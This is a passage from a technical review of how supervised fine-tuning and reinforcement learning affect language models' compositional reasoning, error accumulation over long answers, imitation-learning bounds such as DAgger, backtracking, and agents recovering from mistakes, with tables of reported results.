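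Yang and colleagues favour the other reading, that SFT mostly teaches a format through which the model can use what it already knows. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a study of models' internal features, also concludes that SFT repurposes reasoning abilities the base model already has. When the researchers prevented training from changing the features that the base and tuned models shared, the tuned model could not reason at all. But the reuse of old features does not rule out new ability, because a model could combine them into a new method.

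These interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on very different data. Ten solutions with wrong answers contain almost no mathematics to learn, so the gain from training on them must come mainly from ability the model already had. Hundreds of thousands of traces from a stronger model can contain methods that the student would almost never produce on its own. The best test of new ability would use problems that the base model fails even after thousands of attempts, and check the tuned model's reasoning as well as its answers.

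A single score can also hide losses in particular skills. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested five skills separately in Qwen3 models: calculation, listing all possible cases, following a process over time, recalling facts, and finding errors in a given solution. SFT often greatly improved one skill, usually calculation or finding errors, while others fell below the base model's level, particularly listing cases and following a process. Models trained by RL had more even results.

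## New combinations of familiar steps

A model may do every step of a calculation correctly in training and still fail on a problem that needs more of those steps, or the same steps in a new order. To study this, researchers need a way to compare problems by the steps they contain and how those steps depend on each other.

### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, used computation graphs for this. Each value in a calculation is a node, and arrows lead to it from the values needed to compute it. A simple version of the graph for 7 × 49 has nine nodes:

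| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | The digits in the question |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | The last digit of 63 and the digit to carry |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 343 | 34 followed by 3 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The 34 depends on the 28, which takes one step, and the carried 6, which takes two, so the 34 is in layer 3. The depth of the graph is its highest layer, here 4, and it equals the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

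Width should reflect how many values the model must track at once. After splitting the 63, for example, it still needs the 28, the 6 and the 3. Dziri and colleagues define width as the most common distance from a node to its nearest input, which captures this only indirectly. They also use a simpler measure, the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 2.25 in this example.

Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider, but the individual steps get no harder. Even multiplying two four-digit numbers takes only single-digit products, sums and carries. Multiplication is therefore a good test of whether a model that has learned the steps can also combine them.

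### Past the trained sizes

Dziri and colleagues added two tasks. The first is a standard dynamic programming exercise in which the model chooses numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing two neighbours. From 3, 5, 4, it should choose 3 and 4. The second is a logic puzzle with clues about details such as who lives in which house and what pet they keep.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy approached zero on larger problems. Too little training on these tasks could explain this, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 dynamic-programming problems and 41,000 logic puzzles. For multiplication and dynamic programming, they generated every problem up to a maximum size and kept back a fifth for validation and testing. The dynamic-programming problems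 used lists of at most five numbers, and the puzzles had at most four houses with four attributes each.

GPT-3 trained on answers alone solved nearly all held-out problems of the sizes seen in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. When it was trained on written-out steps, it was again near-perfect within that range and failed on deeper or wider graphs. The second failure is more surprising, because the steps showed a procedure that works for problems of any size.

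Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which researchers call grokking. To test for this, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication problems, for 60 epochs with only the answers and for 40 epochs with the steps written out, at a combined cost of $90,000. The model got no better at multiplying larger numbers. However, the fine-tuning results come from a single model and one way of writing out each procedure, and the researchers note that another way might work better.

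### Shortcuts and familiar fragments

Dziri and colleagues then investigated how GPT-3 solved the problems it got right. They first looked for parts of an answer that a model could predict without the full calculation. For an output digit Y and a set of input digits X, they computed the relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of Y, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. The ratio is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y.

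The last digits of two numbers fully determine the last digit of their product. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 = 63 gives the final 3. The first digits of the numbers help predict the first digit of the product but do not determine it, since 7 × 41 is 287 and 7 × 49 is 343. The models learned these patterns, along with the rough size of the answer and its number of trailing zeros, so they often got parts of a wrong answer right.

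The researchers treat both patterns as shortcuts, but the first-digit pattern is better evidence of one because it is only a correlation. The last-digit rule is valid arithmetic for numbers of any length, and ordinary long multiplication also uses it.

Dziri and colleagues also counted how often larger fragments of the graph occurred in the training data, where each fragment was the part leading to one value in the model's working. For instance, the fragment that produces the carried 6 in 7 × 49 also occurs in 7 × 89. Fragments from correctly solved test problems were much more frequent in the training data than fragments from problems the model got wrong. The researchers conclude that models like GPT-3 mostly match familiar fragments instead of applying a general method, though they say only that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct answers.

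This correlation does not rule out that the model learned a general procedure, because a model with an imperfect one would also make fewer mistakes on steps it had seen more often. A better experiment would vary how often a fragment appears in the training data and keep everything else the same. The researchers also had no access to GPT-3's internal activity, so they could not check which earlier steps it used.

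Dziri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in the written steps. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, it has made a local error. If it then takes 2 as the last digit, that step is correct but the value is wrong, which is a propagation error. If it instead writes 3, the last digit of the correct product, it has reached the right value by a wrong step, which is a restoration error. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, so part of the problem was that mistakes build up over a long answer. But among the model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from its training, 82.3 per cent had at least one error in the working, so the written steps were evidently not the only source of these answers.

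### Rotating and shifting letters

Pretraining text contains a lot of multiplication, so it is hard to know which fragments GPT-3 had already seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters. They used two main operations, one that rotates every letter 13 places through the alphabet and one that moves the first letter of the string to the end. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting the result gives CCYRN. Each demonstration contains the original string, the names of the operations, the intermediate string and the answer.

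The models were 100 per cent accurate on combinations of operations that appeared in the training data. The table shows their results on new combinations of the same operations.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct (%) | Answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
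| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the models wrote the correct intermediate string and then applied the wrong second operation. A model trained only on rotate–shift made a similar error when it had to rotate HUSP twice, which should give HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC, then shifted the letters to get HFCU.

The last two rows show the opposite mismatch, where the models wrote the wrong steps but got the right answer. They wrote the intermediate string for the order they were trained on, and the answer was still right because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. Shifting APPLE to PPLEA and then rotating it also gives CCYRN. To rule out such accidental right answers, Zhao and colleagues introduced an operation that reverses the string. The order of shifting and reversing does affect the result,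 and models trained on one order got both the steps and the answers wrong on the other.

So the chain of thought and the final answer can each be correct when the other is wrong. It is less clear that the models were unable to learn the general rule, because the training data also fit other rules. In the first row, every training example that begins with a rotation continues with a shift, so a model that ignores the name of the second operation in these examples fits the data just as well as one that uses it.

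The models quickly learned to handle unseen operations when examples of them made up about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar cases. But there are 456,976 possible four-letter strings, so a few examples cannot supply the answers for most of them. The models must have reused a good deal of what they had already learned.

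Models trained from scratch on letter strings also lack the knowledge that pretraining provides. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two pretrained models on the same kind of data. On new combinations, Llama 3 8B gave a completely correct response 8.52 per cent of the time and Qwen3 14B only 0.01 per cent. These results answer only part of the objection, because the prompts called the operations F1 and F2, names that mean nothing in ordinary text. An instruction in words, such as "rotate the letters twice", would have better tested what pretraining contributes.

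### What the bound can prove

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They bound a model's expected loss on test problems as follows:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B · TV(train, test) + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average loss on the n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and the inequality is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common.

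Suppose each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, so that B = 1 and the loss is the error rate. Suppose also that the model makes no mistakes on its training data, and that there is enough of this data to make the last term negligible. If every test problem uses a new combination, TV is 1, and the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 2. Every model satisfies this, even one that gets every problem wrong. An upper limit on error can guarantee good performance when the training and test data are similar, but it cannot show that a model will fail when they differ.

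The proof also has a gap. Its last term comes from an inequality that applies to a model chosen independently of the n examples, but training fits the model to those examples.

Another theorem in the paper does predict that the chance of a correct response falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. But the proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. That assumption is the very claim in dispute, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

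### When models do combine what they have learned

Similar experiments can have the opposite result. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on artificial facts that linked 2,000 entities through 200 kinds of relation. In everyday terms, one fact might give a person's birthplace and another the country it is in. The model saw every fact on its own, but the two-step questions in its training data used only 95 per cent of them. The hardest test questions combined facts from the other 5 per cent, through pairs of relations that never occurred together in training.

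When the training examples gave only the final answer, the model eventually learned to answer new questions that combined familiar pairs of relations, but it never learned to answer questions with new pairs, even after millions of training steps. When the examples also named the intermediate entity, the model was almost perfect on familiar pairs after about 4,000 steps and improved substantially on new ones.

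As in the cafeteria problem, writing out one step leaves only one more to do. Without the written step, the network has to find the birthplace in its earlier layers and the country in the remaining ones. When the pair was familiar, Yao and colleagues could read the intermediate entity from the third of eight layers in the model trained with steps, compared with the fifth in the model trained without them. The error bound they derive is another upper limit, so it cannot explain why the model without steps failed.

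Both groups trained models from scratch on artificial data with written steps, so a lack of pretraining cannot explain why their results differ. The variety of combinations is a more likely cause. Two hundred relations can form 40,000 ordered pairs, whereas the letter models in the table were trained on three combinations at most. The letter models were also trained on the operations only in pairs, while the other model learned each fact separately. Zhang and colleagues' string-replacement networks needed many different rules in training before they could apply new ones.

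Variety may not always be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which larger models and more data led to success on unseen combinations if coverage was sufficient, but also a study in which coverage alone was not enough. Yu and colleagues discuss both evidence for composition and reports of memorisation, such as failures when the rules of a card game change. They suggest that poor generalisation may result from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of SFT.

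The prompt can also affect whether a model combines familiar steps. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) reports that transformers could connect pieces of knowledge that had appeared only separately in training if the prompt contained a few worked examples with the steps in the right order. They did poorly without these examples. A model may therefore have learned the pieces and still fail a test that doesn't show how to combine them.

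Changes in length seem harder. Letter models trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong. When asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, one of them wrote TYYV instead of TYYDV. It dropped a letter, which left the answer at four letters, the length used in training. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, the two pretrained models got almost every one-step and three-step problem wrong.

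Transformers can learn arithmetic that extends to numbers longer than those in their training data. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments that did this by encoding the task's structure in each token's position information. For example, digits with the same place value can share a position label, so that the network can identify which digits to add. But this method requires someone to know the task's structure in advance, so it would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model that has to solve many kinds of problem.

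### Longer chains after SFT and RL

He and colleagues compared SFT and RL on operations that programs perform on stored data. For example, the model might start with the list 1, 2, 3 and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the list becomes 1, 2, 4, 3, then 2, 4, 3, and finally 2, 5, 4, 3.

Researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. For SFT, a program wrote the steps from fixed templates, while in RL the reward depended only on the final answer. The SFT model did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer problems, where the RL model's accuracy fell less. Some of this difference could come from the templates, since the researchers did not report results for SFT on solutions the model had written itself.

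RL did not remove the need to train on combinations. When the researchers used it to train a model on single insertions and deletions, the model improved little or not at all on sequences that mixed the two. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. They explain this with a bound on the probability of failure:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps in the training data, and C measures how well these data cover the situations that arise in a longer problem. Suppose ε is 0.5 per cent and the problem has 20 steps. If the training data contain each situation in the same proportion as the longer problems do, C is 20, and at most 10 per cent of the answers can be wrong. If one kind of situation is ten times rarer in the training data, C rises to 200 and the bound rises to 100 per cent. This is also only an upper limit, so it does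 not predict that a model will fail. But the researchers prove that failure can reach the limit in the worst case, so low error on single steps does not guarantee success on a sequence.

Training on short combinations can prepare a model for longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes RL on mathematics problems made by joining two existing problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4 per cent accuracy on combinations of three problems, compared with 40.3 per cent after RL without joined problems. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent.

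A longer problem may just repeat a familiar pattern, however, rather than require a new combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates length from pattern using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. The paper sorts solutions by how many numbers they use and by the shape of the calculation. After RL, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and used shapes they had not encountered there. They remained unreliable when most of the calculation was nested on the right, as in 9 − (8 − (7 − 5)).

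Language models can combine familiar steps in new ways. The strongest models of late 2026, whose training goes beyond SFT, prove open mathematical conjectures, which requires long arguments that nobody had written before. Dziri and colleagues suggested in 2023 that transformers might be inherently limited on problems that require many dependent steps, but any limits that remain have not prevented these proofs.

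### Changed wording and memorised theorems

A problem can also look different while the steps to solve it stay the same. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which irrelevant phrases or altered symbols greatly reduced the scores of leading models, though those models are now old. In their own experiments, they inserted, deleted and replaced tokens in prompts for the letter task. At a noise level of 5 per cent, fully correct responses fell from 100 to 32.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B and to 10.0 per cent for Qwen3 14B. This test is harsher than rewording, because deleting a letter or an operation changes the problem.

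Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, tested how sensitive models are to particular words. They asked models whether Pythagoras' theorem applied to a triangle with an angle of a given size. The correct answer was yes only at 90 degrees, but adding the words "right angle" made models lean towards yes at other sizes too. In questions about a circle and its tangent, ordinary SFT made the models more likely to identify the wrong angle as a right angle.

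The researchers argue that training on worked solutions encourages a model to memorise which words and steps tend to occur together. They instead turned the solutions in the MATH training set into about 6,400 descriptions of theorems and other principles. Each description states when the theorem applies, gives counterexamples, and explains which part of a problem each variable stands for. Further examples chain two to five theorems together. The table compares SFT on this material with SFT on ordinary solutions from the same source. GSM1K is a set of newly written school problems in the style of GSM8K.

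| Model and test | Before training (%) | After ordinary SFT (%) | After theorem SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-500 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM1K | 56.3 | 39.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM1K | 73.9 | 64.2 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM1K | 39.9 | 26.7 | 41.4 |

Theorem SFT did better in every row, so SFT on ordinary solutions is not the only way to learn from the same problems. But the datasets differ in more than their treatment of theorems. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, and in the paper's examples ordinary SFT led to much shorter working, which may have lowered their scores. On the mathematics questions in LiveBench, another benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B did better after ordinary SFT (45.4 per cent) than after theorem SFT (42.4 per cent).

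Better scores also do not prove that a model applies the theorems correctly. Peng and colleagues present as a success one model's solution to (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. When the model expanded the right-hand side, it wrote 400x instead of 600x. It later wrote a factorisation that does not follow from its own equation but gives the correct roots, 3, 5 and 7. Dziri and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a restoration error.

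## Errors that build up over a long answer

If a model writes 400x where its working should have 600x, it has to continue from a wrong equation, and few demonstrations prepare it for that. This problem is called exposure bias. SFT trains the model to continue correct text, but in use the model continues text it wrote itself. The problem matters most in long answers, because the model has more chances to make a mistake and more text to write after one.

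*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the common worry that, because no model fits its training data perfectly, small errors accumulate and the text drifts further from the data as it gets longer. How serious this is depends on how often the model makes a first mistake and what it does next.

### A simple estimate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. An answer with t steps is then correct with probability pᵗ. If the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of its 100-step answers are correct (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

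Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step is 99 per cent accurate, the success rate falls to half after about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, this takes about 690 steps. The formula can therefore support opposite conclusions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", while Sinha and colleagues point out that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

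Both assumptions are doubtful. Models can correct mistakes, for example by checking a sum and rewriting it. If a model makes errors in 1 per cent of its steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1 per cent of its steps leave a lasting error, and about 90 per cent of 100-step answers come out right.

Errors are also not independent, and may be concentrated in hard problems. An average error rate of 1 per cent per step could come from a tenth of the answers having a rate of 10 per cent while the other 90 per cent of answers have no errors.

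One error can also make the next more likely, which makes recovery harder. This doesn't change the share of answers with no errors, which depends only on how often the model goes wrong after correct text. Sinha and colleagues measured the effect with a task that requires no planning. The prompt paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

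They then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and checked whether, at turn 100, it correctly updated whatever total it had been given. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model became. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct. This is likely because the models continue the pattern in the text, including a pattern of mistakes.

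Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before each answer did not show the effect. RL may not be the only reason, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and shortening the history also helped the other models. The experiment also does not isolate SFT, because it compares finished models.

The effect of earlier mistakes also varies between models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. The correlation between the two accuracies across problems was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly did well on the same problems in both conditions, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

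A model with a low error rate can still complete many steps correctly. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, added more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. By the simple estimate, that means at most about one lasting error per 10,000 steps.

### The cost of leaving the expert's path

Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert's actions, studied this problem before large language models existed. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked with video games such as a racing game, where a small steering error can take the car to a part of the track the expert never visited. Their main bound is

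extra cost ≤ T²ε

T is the number of steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over situations the expert reaches. The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Leaving the path therefore adds at most T²ε to the expected total loss.

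Suppose a model keeps a running total and earns a point for each correct total. If it makes one mistake at step 30 of 100 and adds correctly after that, every total from step 30 onwards is wrong, and it loses 71 points. With an error rate of 0.01 per cent per step, it loses about half a point on average over 100 steps, compared with 0.01 points if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the loss. If only the final total earns a point, the model can lose at most that point, and its average loss is at most Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate per step. This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

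Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would take there. The learner adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and repeats the process. The training data therefore include situations that follow the learner's own mistakes.

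DAgger's corresponding bound is uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most harm one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a calculation, u is usually small, because the expert can redo the wrong line. It can be larger when an agent sends an email to the wrong person, because even a perfect expert may not be able to undo the harm. When u is as large as T, DAgger's bound is no better than the original one.

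DAgger also needs an expert to label thousands of unusual situations, which is expensive if the expert is a person, but sometimes a program can do it. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to models that search for several passages in turn to answer a question. Because the relevant passages are already known, a program can determine what the model should look for next, even after it has retrieved a wrong one.

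### When length does not matter

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how low training can make that rate. Behaviour cloning is the imitation-learning term for supervised training on an expert's demonstrations, so SFT is an example of it. For the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

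J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is the average total reward, R is the largest total reward possible, n is the number of complete demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of different models that training could choose from. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. If only a correct final answer earns a point, R is 1 for an answer of any length. If every step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps, so the bound grows in proportion to length instead of with its square.

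The proof compares whole responses instead of single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, both are continuing the same text, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is writing. The expert's demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate how often the learner will depart from what the expert would write. The logarithmic loss suits this argument because it depends on the probability of the whole response.

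This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. Their bound grows quickly because it holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues show that this rate can fall, since longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from. For example, a learner that departs from the expert in 5 per cent of responses makes about one departure in 2,000 steps if the responses have 100 steps, and one in 20,000 if they have 1,000.

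The bound shows how the loss changes with length when everything else stays the same, but it gives no useful number for a real language model. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, log |Π| is about 78 billion, far more than the number of demonstrations in any SFT dataset.

Foster and colleagues also trained networks to imitate experts. The gap between learner and expert did not grow with length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in a task where the model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, for example by following "([" with "])". The researchers think this happened because longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert, which increases |Π|. Long proofs may be more like the bracket task than the walking task, because later steps can depend on many earlier results.

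### When a small model imitates a large one

The proof assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that the total reward has a limit, as it does if only the final answer counts. It also assumes that the expert always responds to the same situation in the same way, that the set of possible learners includes an exact copy of the expert, and that training finds the model with the lowest loss. These last three assumptions are much less likely to hold in distillation.

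A teacher model usually samples its responses, so it can solve the same problem in different ways. For such teachers, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker bound. It still doesn't depend on length if the total reward has a fixed limit, but with n demonstrations the loss generally shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

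A small student may also be unable to match its teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measured the distance between two models by comparing the probabilities they assign to whole responses. In the cases they constructed, the best available student stays close to the teacher, but training with the usual loss selects one whose distance grows with response length. Ignoring constant factors, if the best student is at a distance of 0.001, training on 100-token responses could produce one at 0.1.

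This could happen because the loss can be lower for a model that sometimes writes nonsense than for one that rarely uses a demonstrated method, as in the example of methods A and B. If this gives the student even a small chance of writing nonsense at every step, the risk adds up over a long answer.

Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token, including DAgger-style methods, can avoid this growth in the worst case. Another method can avoid it but takes too much computation to be practical. These worst-case results do not show how much an ordinary distilled model loses.

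DAgger can still help a limited student in another way. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to fix at the second step. A student trained on expert demonstrations has to learn the difficult first action, while one trained with DAgger also encounters its own bad first actions and can learn the easy fix instead.

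### Learning to turn back

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, analyse recovery in a simple setting where reasoning is a search through a graph. The path from the start leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link consists of L parallel edges between the same two points, like equivalent ways of writing one step. Each branch ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. The model chooses its next move based on the edge it just crossed and the direction it was going. It cannot tell which branch leads to the target, so it has to try them. Before fine-tuning, it chooses at random among the edges at each point, including those that lead back.

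The SFT demonstrations are shortest paths from the start to a leaf, like polished solutions, so they contain only forward moves. Training on them makes the model almost certain to continue forward once it is moving forward, but leaves its choices on the way back random.

This greatly slows the search when the model reaches a wrong leaf. Each time it crosses a link backwards, one edge leads further back and L edges return through that link, so it keeps going back with a probability of only 1/(L + 1). If it turns around, it goes all the way to the leaf again, as it was trained to do. With three links of five edges each, Wei and Kim's equations give an average of about 1,580 moves to return from the leaf to the fork, compared with seven for a model that never turns around. The search time grows exponentially with K.

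In RL with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for each move. It generates its own failed searches, and the penalty lowers its total reward when it wanders back and forth. Wei and Kim prove that it learns to go forward to a leaf and, if the leaf is wrong, straight back to the fork. Its search time is proportional to W × K. The SFT model can close much of the gap if a separate program stops it from crossing any edge twice in the same direction, which makes its search time proportional to W × K × L.

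They also prove that SFT on the RL model's search records teaches the same efficient backtracking. The difficulty therefore comes from demonstrations that never backtrack, and the SFT loss can teach a model to backtrack if the data include examples of it.

The model in these proofs is much simpler than a language model. It has separate parameters for each edge and direction, so what it learns in one place does not affect what it does elsewhere. A language model uses the same parameters everywhere and may have learned from pretraining text to reconsider a failed approach. The theorem shows what SFT on clean solutions fails to teach the model in the graph, but a language model may already know it before SFT.

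Like the RL search records, long chains of thought from reasoning models include dead ends and corrections, which may partly explain why they are such effective training data. Li, Cao and colleagues' student did slightly worse when trained without the sentences containing words such as "wait", though they did not test separately whether it recovered from mistakes less often. By contrast, the harmful demonstrations in Misra and colleagues' experiment contained no corrections.

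Developers can also add corrections on purpose. Yu and colleagues describe a method called SPOT, in which a stronger model corrects faulty steps with as few edits as possible. Training then reinforces the corrected steps and penalises the faulty ones. Plain SFT has no such penalty, so if its demonstrations contain a mistake followed by a correction, the loss raises the probability of both unless developers mask the mistake.

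### Agents in unfamiliar situations

Mistakes can be harder to undo for agents, which are models that use tools to take actions such as editing files or sending messages. A wrong action stays in the text the model reads and may also change the environment it works in.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far agents drift from their expert. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the students, on attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert, to fix software bugs. For ten bugs, they collected 50 attempts by each model. At every turn, they used another network to convert the whole history into a list of numbers, then compared the students' and the expert's distributions. The distance rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30, then more slowly. Different samples of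 the expert's own attempts stayed close together.

This shows that the students reach increasingly unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that these situations cause their failures. To test whether training on such situations helps, the researchers let a student start each task and had the expert take over after a random number of turns, up to 30. They kept only attempts that passed the software's tests and trained only on the expert's part. The table shows the share of bugs the 32-billion-parameter student fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

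| Further training of the student | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert demonstrations | 36.0 |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations | 39.0 |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full demonstrations | 40.0 |
| Takeovers and demonstrations, without masking the student's turns | 31.8 |

The last row supports masking the student's turns from the loss. When the loss included them along with the expert's, nearly all the benefit disappeared, even though every attempt had ended in success. The student needed its own mistakes in context without being trained to reproduce them. But masking made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter student.

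The gain over ordinary demonstrations is also modest, at four percentage points, or 20 bugs. Evaluation details can change a score by nearly as much. Another model trained on about 5,000 expert demonstrations scored 36.4 per cent in Lauffer and colleagues' tests but 40.2 per cent in its developers' tests.

A teacher model may take over too early, before the student has made a mistake, or too late to save the attempt. In *JudgeMix*, Hsieh, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore had a strong model, GLM-5.1, judge every action the student proposed and replace any that were unacceptable. To train the student to recover from mistakes, they also carried out rejected actions separately, recorded the results, and had GLM-5.1 demonstrate what to do next.

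The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by two Qwen3.5 models trained on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. In the DAgger-style method, either the student or the expert, chosen at random, took each step, and the expert supplied the training action for every step.

| Training data | 2B, familiar tools | 2B, new tools | 9B, familiar tools | 9B, new tools |
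|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 32.1 | 19.2 | 77.4 | 65.0 |
| Student's attempts, labelled by the expert | 17.2 | 8.0 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| DAgger-style mixture | 35.6 | 19.2 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| JudgeMix without recovery examples | 33.4 | 18.3 | 77.5 | 68.2 |
| JudgeMix | 40.9 | 23.3 | 78.7 | 69.8 |

Adding recovery examples raised the smaller model's score by 7.5 points with familiar tools and 5 points with new ones. Without them, JudgeMix was hardly better than ordinary demonstrations. The larger model gained less than 2 points, probably because it made fewer mistakes. Part of the gain may come from having more training examples, since the recovery examples were added to the rest.

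The second row shows that training only on the student's own attempts can backfire. The smaller model could complete almost no tasks before training, so its attempts rarely reached the later stages, and the expert could seldom show it how to finish. An agent needs examples of successfully completed tasks as well as practice in recovering from errors.

Hsieh and colleagues then varied the weight the loss gave to steps where the student's own action was already acceptable. The larger model did best when these steps had no weight, and the smaller one when they had half weight. Imitating the expert on these steps may therefore be wasteful or even harmful.

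An agent can also reach an unfamiliar situation without making a mistake. In *Align While Search* (2025), agents looked for objects in simulated homes whose layout changed from run to run. After SFT on expert searches, most of their failures came from repeating search patterns that they had learned in training but that did not suit the new home. Correcting the agent's own errors would not necessarily fix this, because its first action in an unfamiliar home can already be wrong.

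## When the rules of a task change

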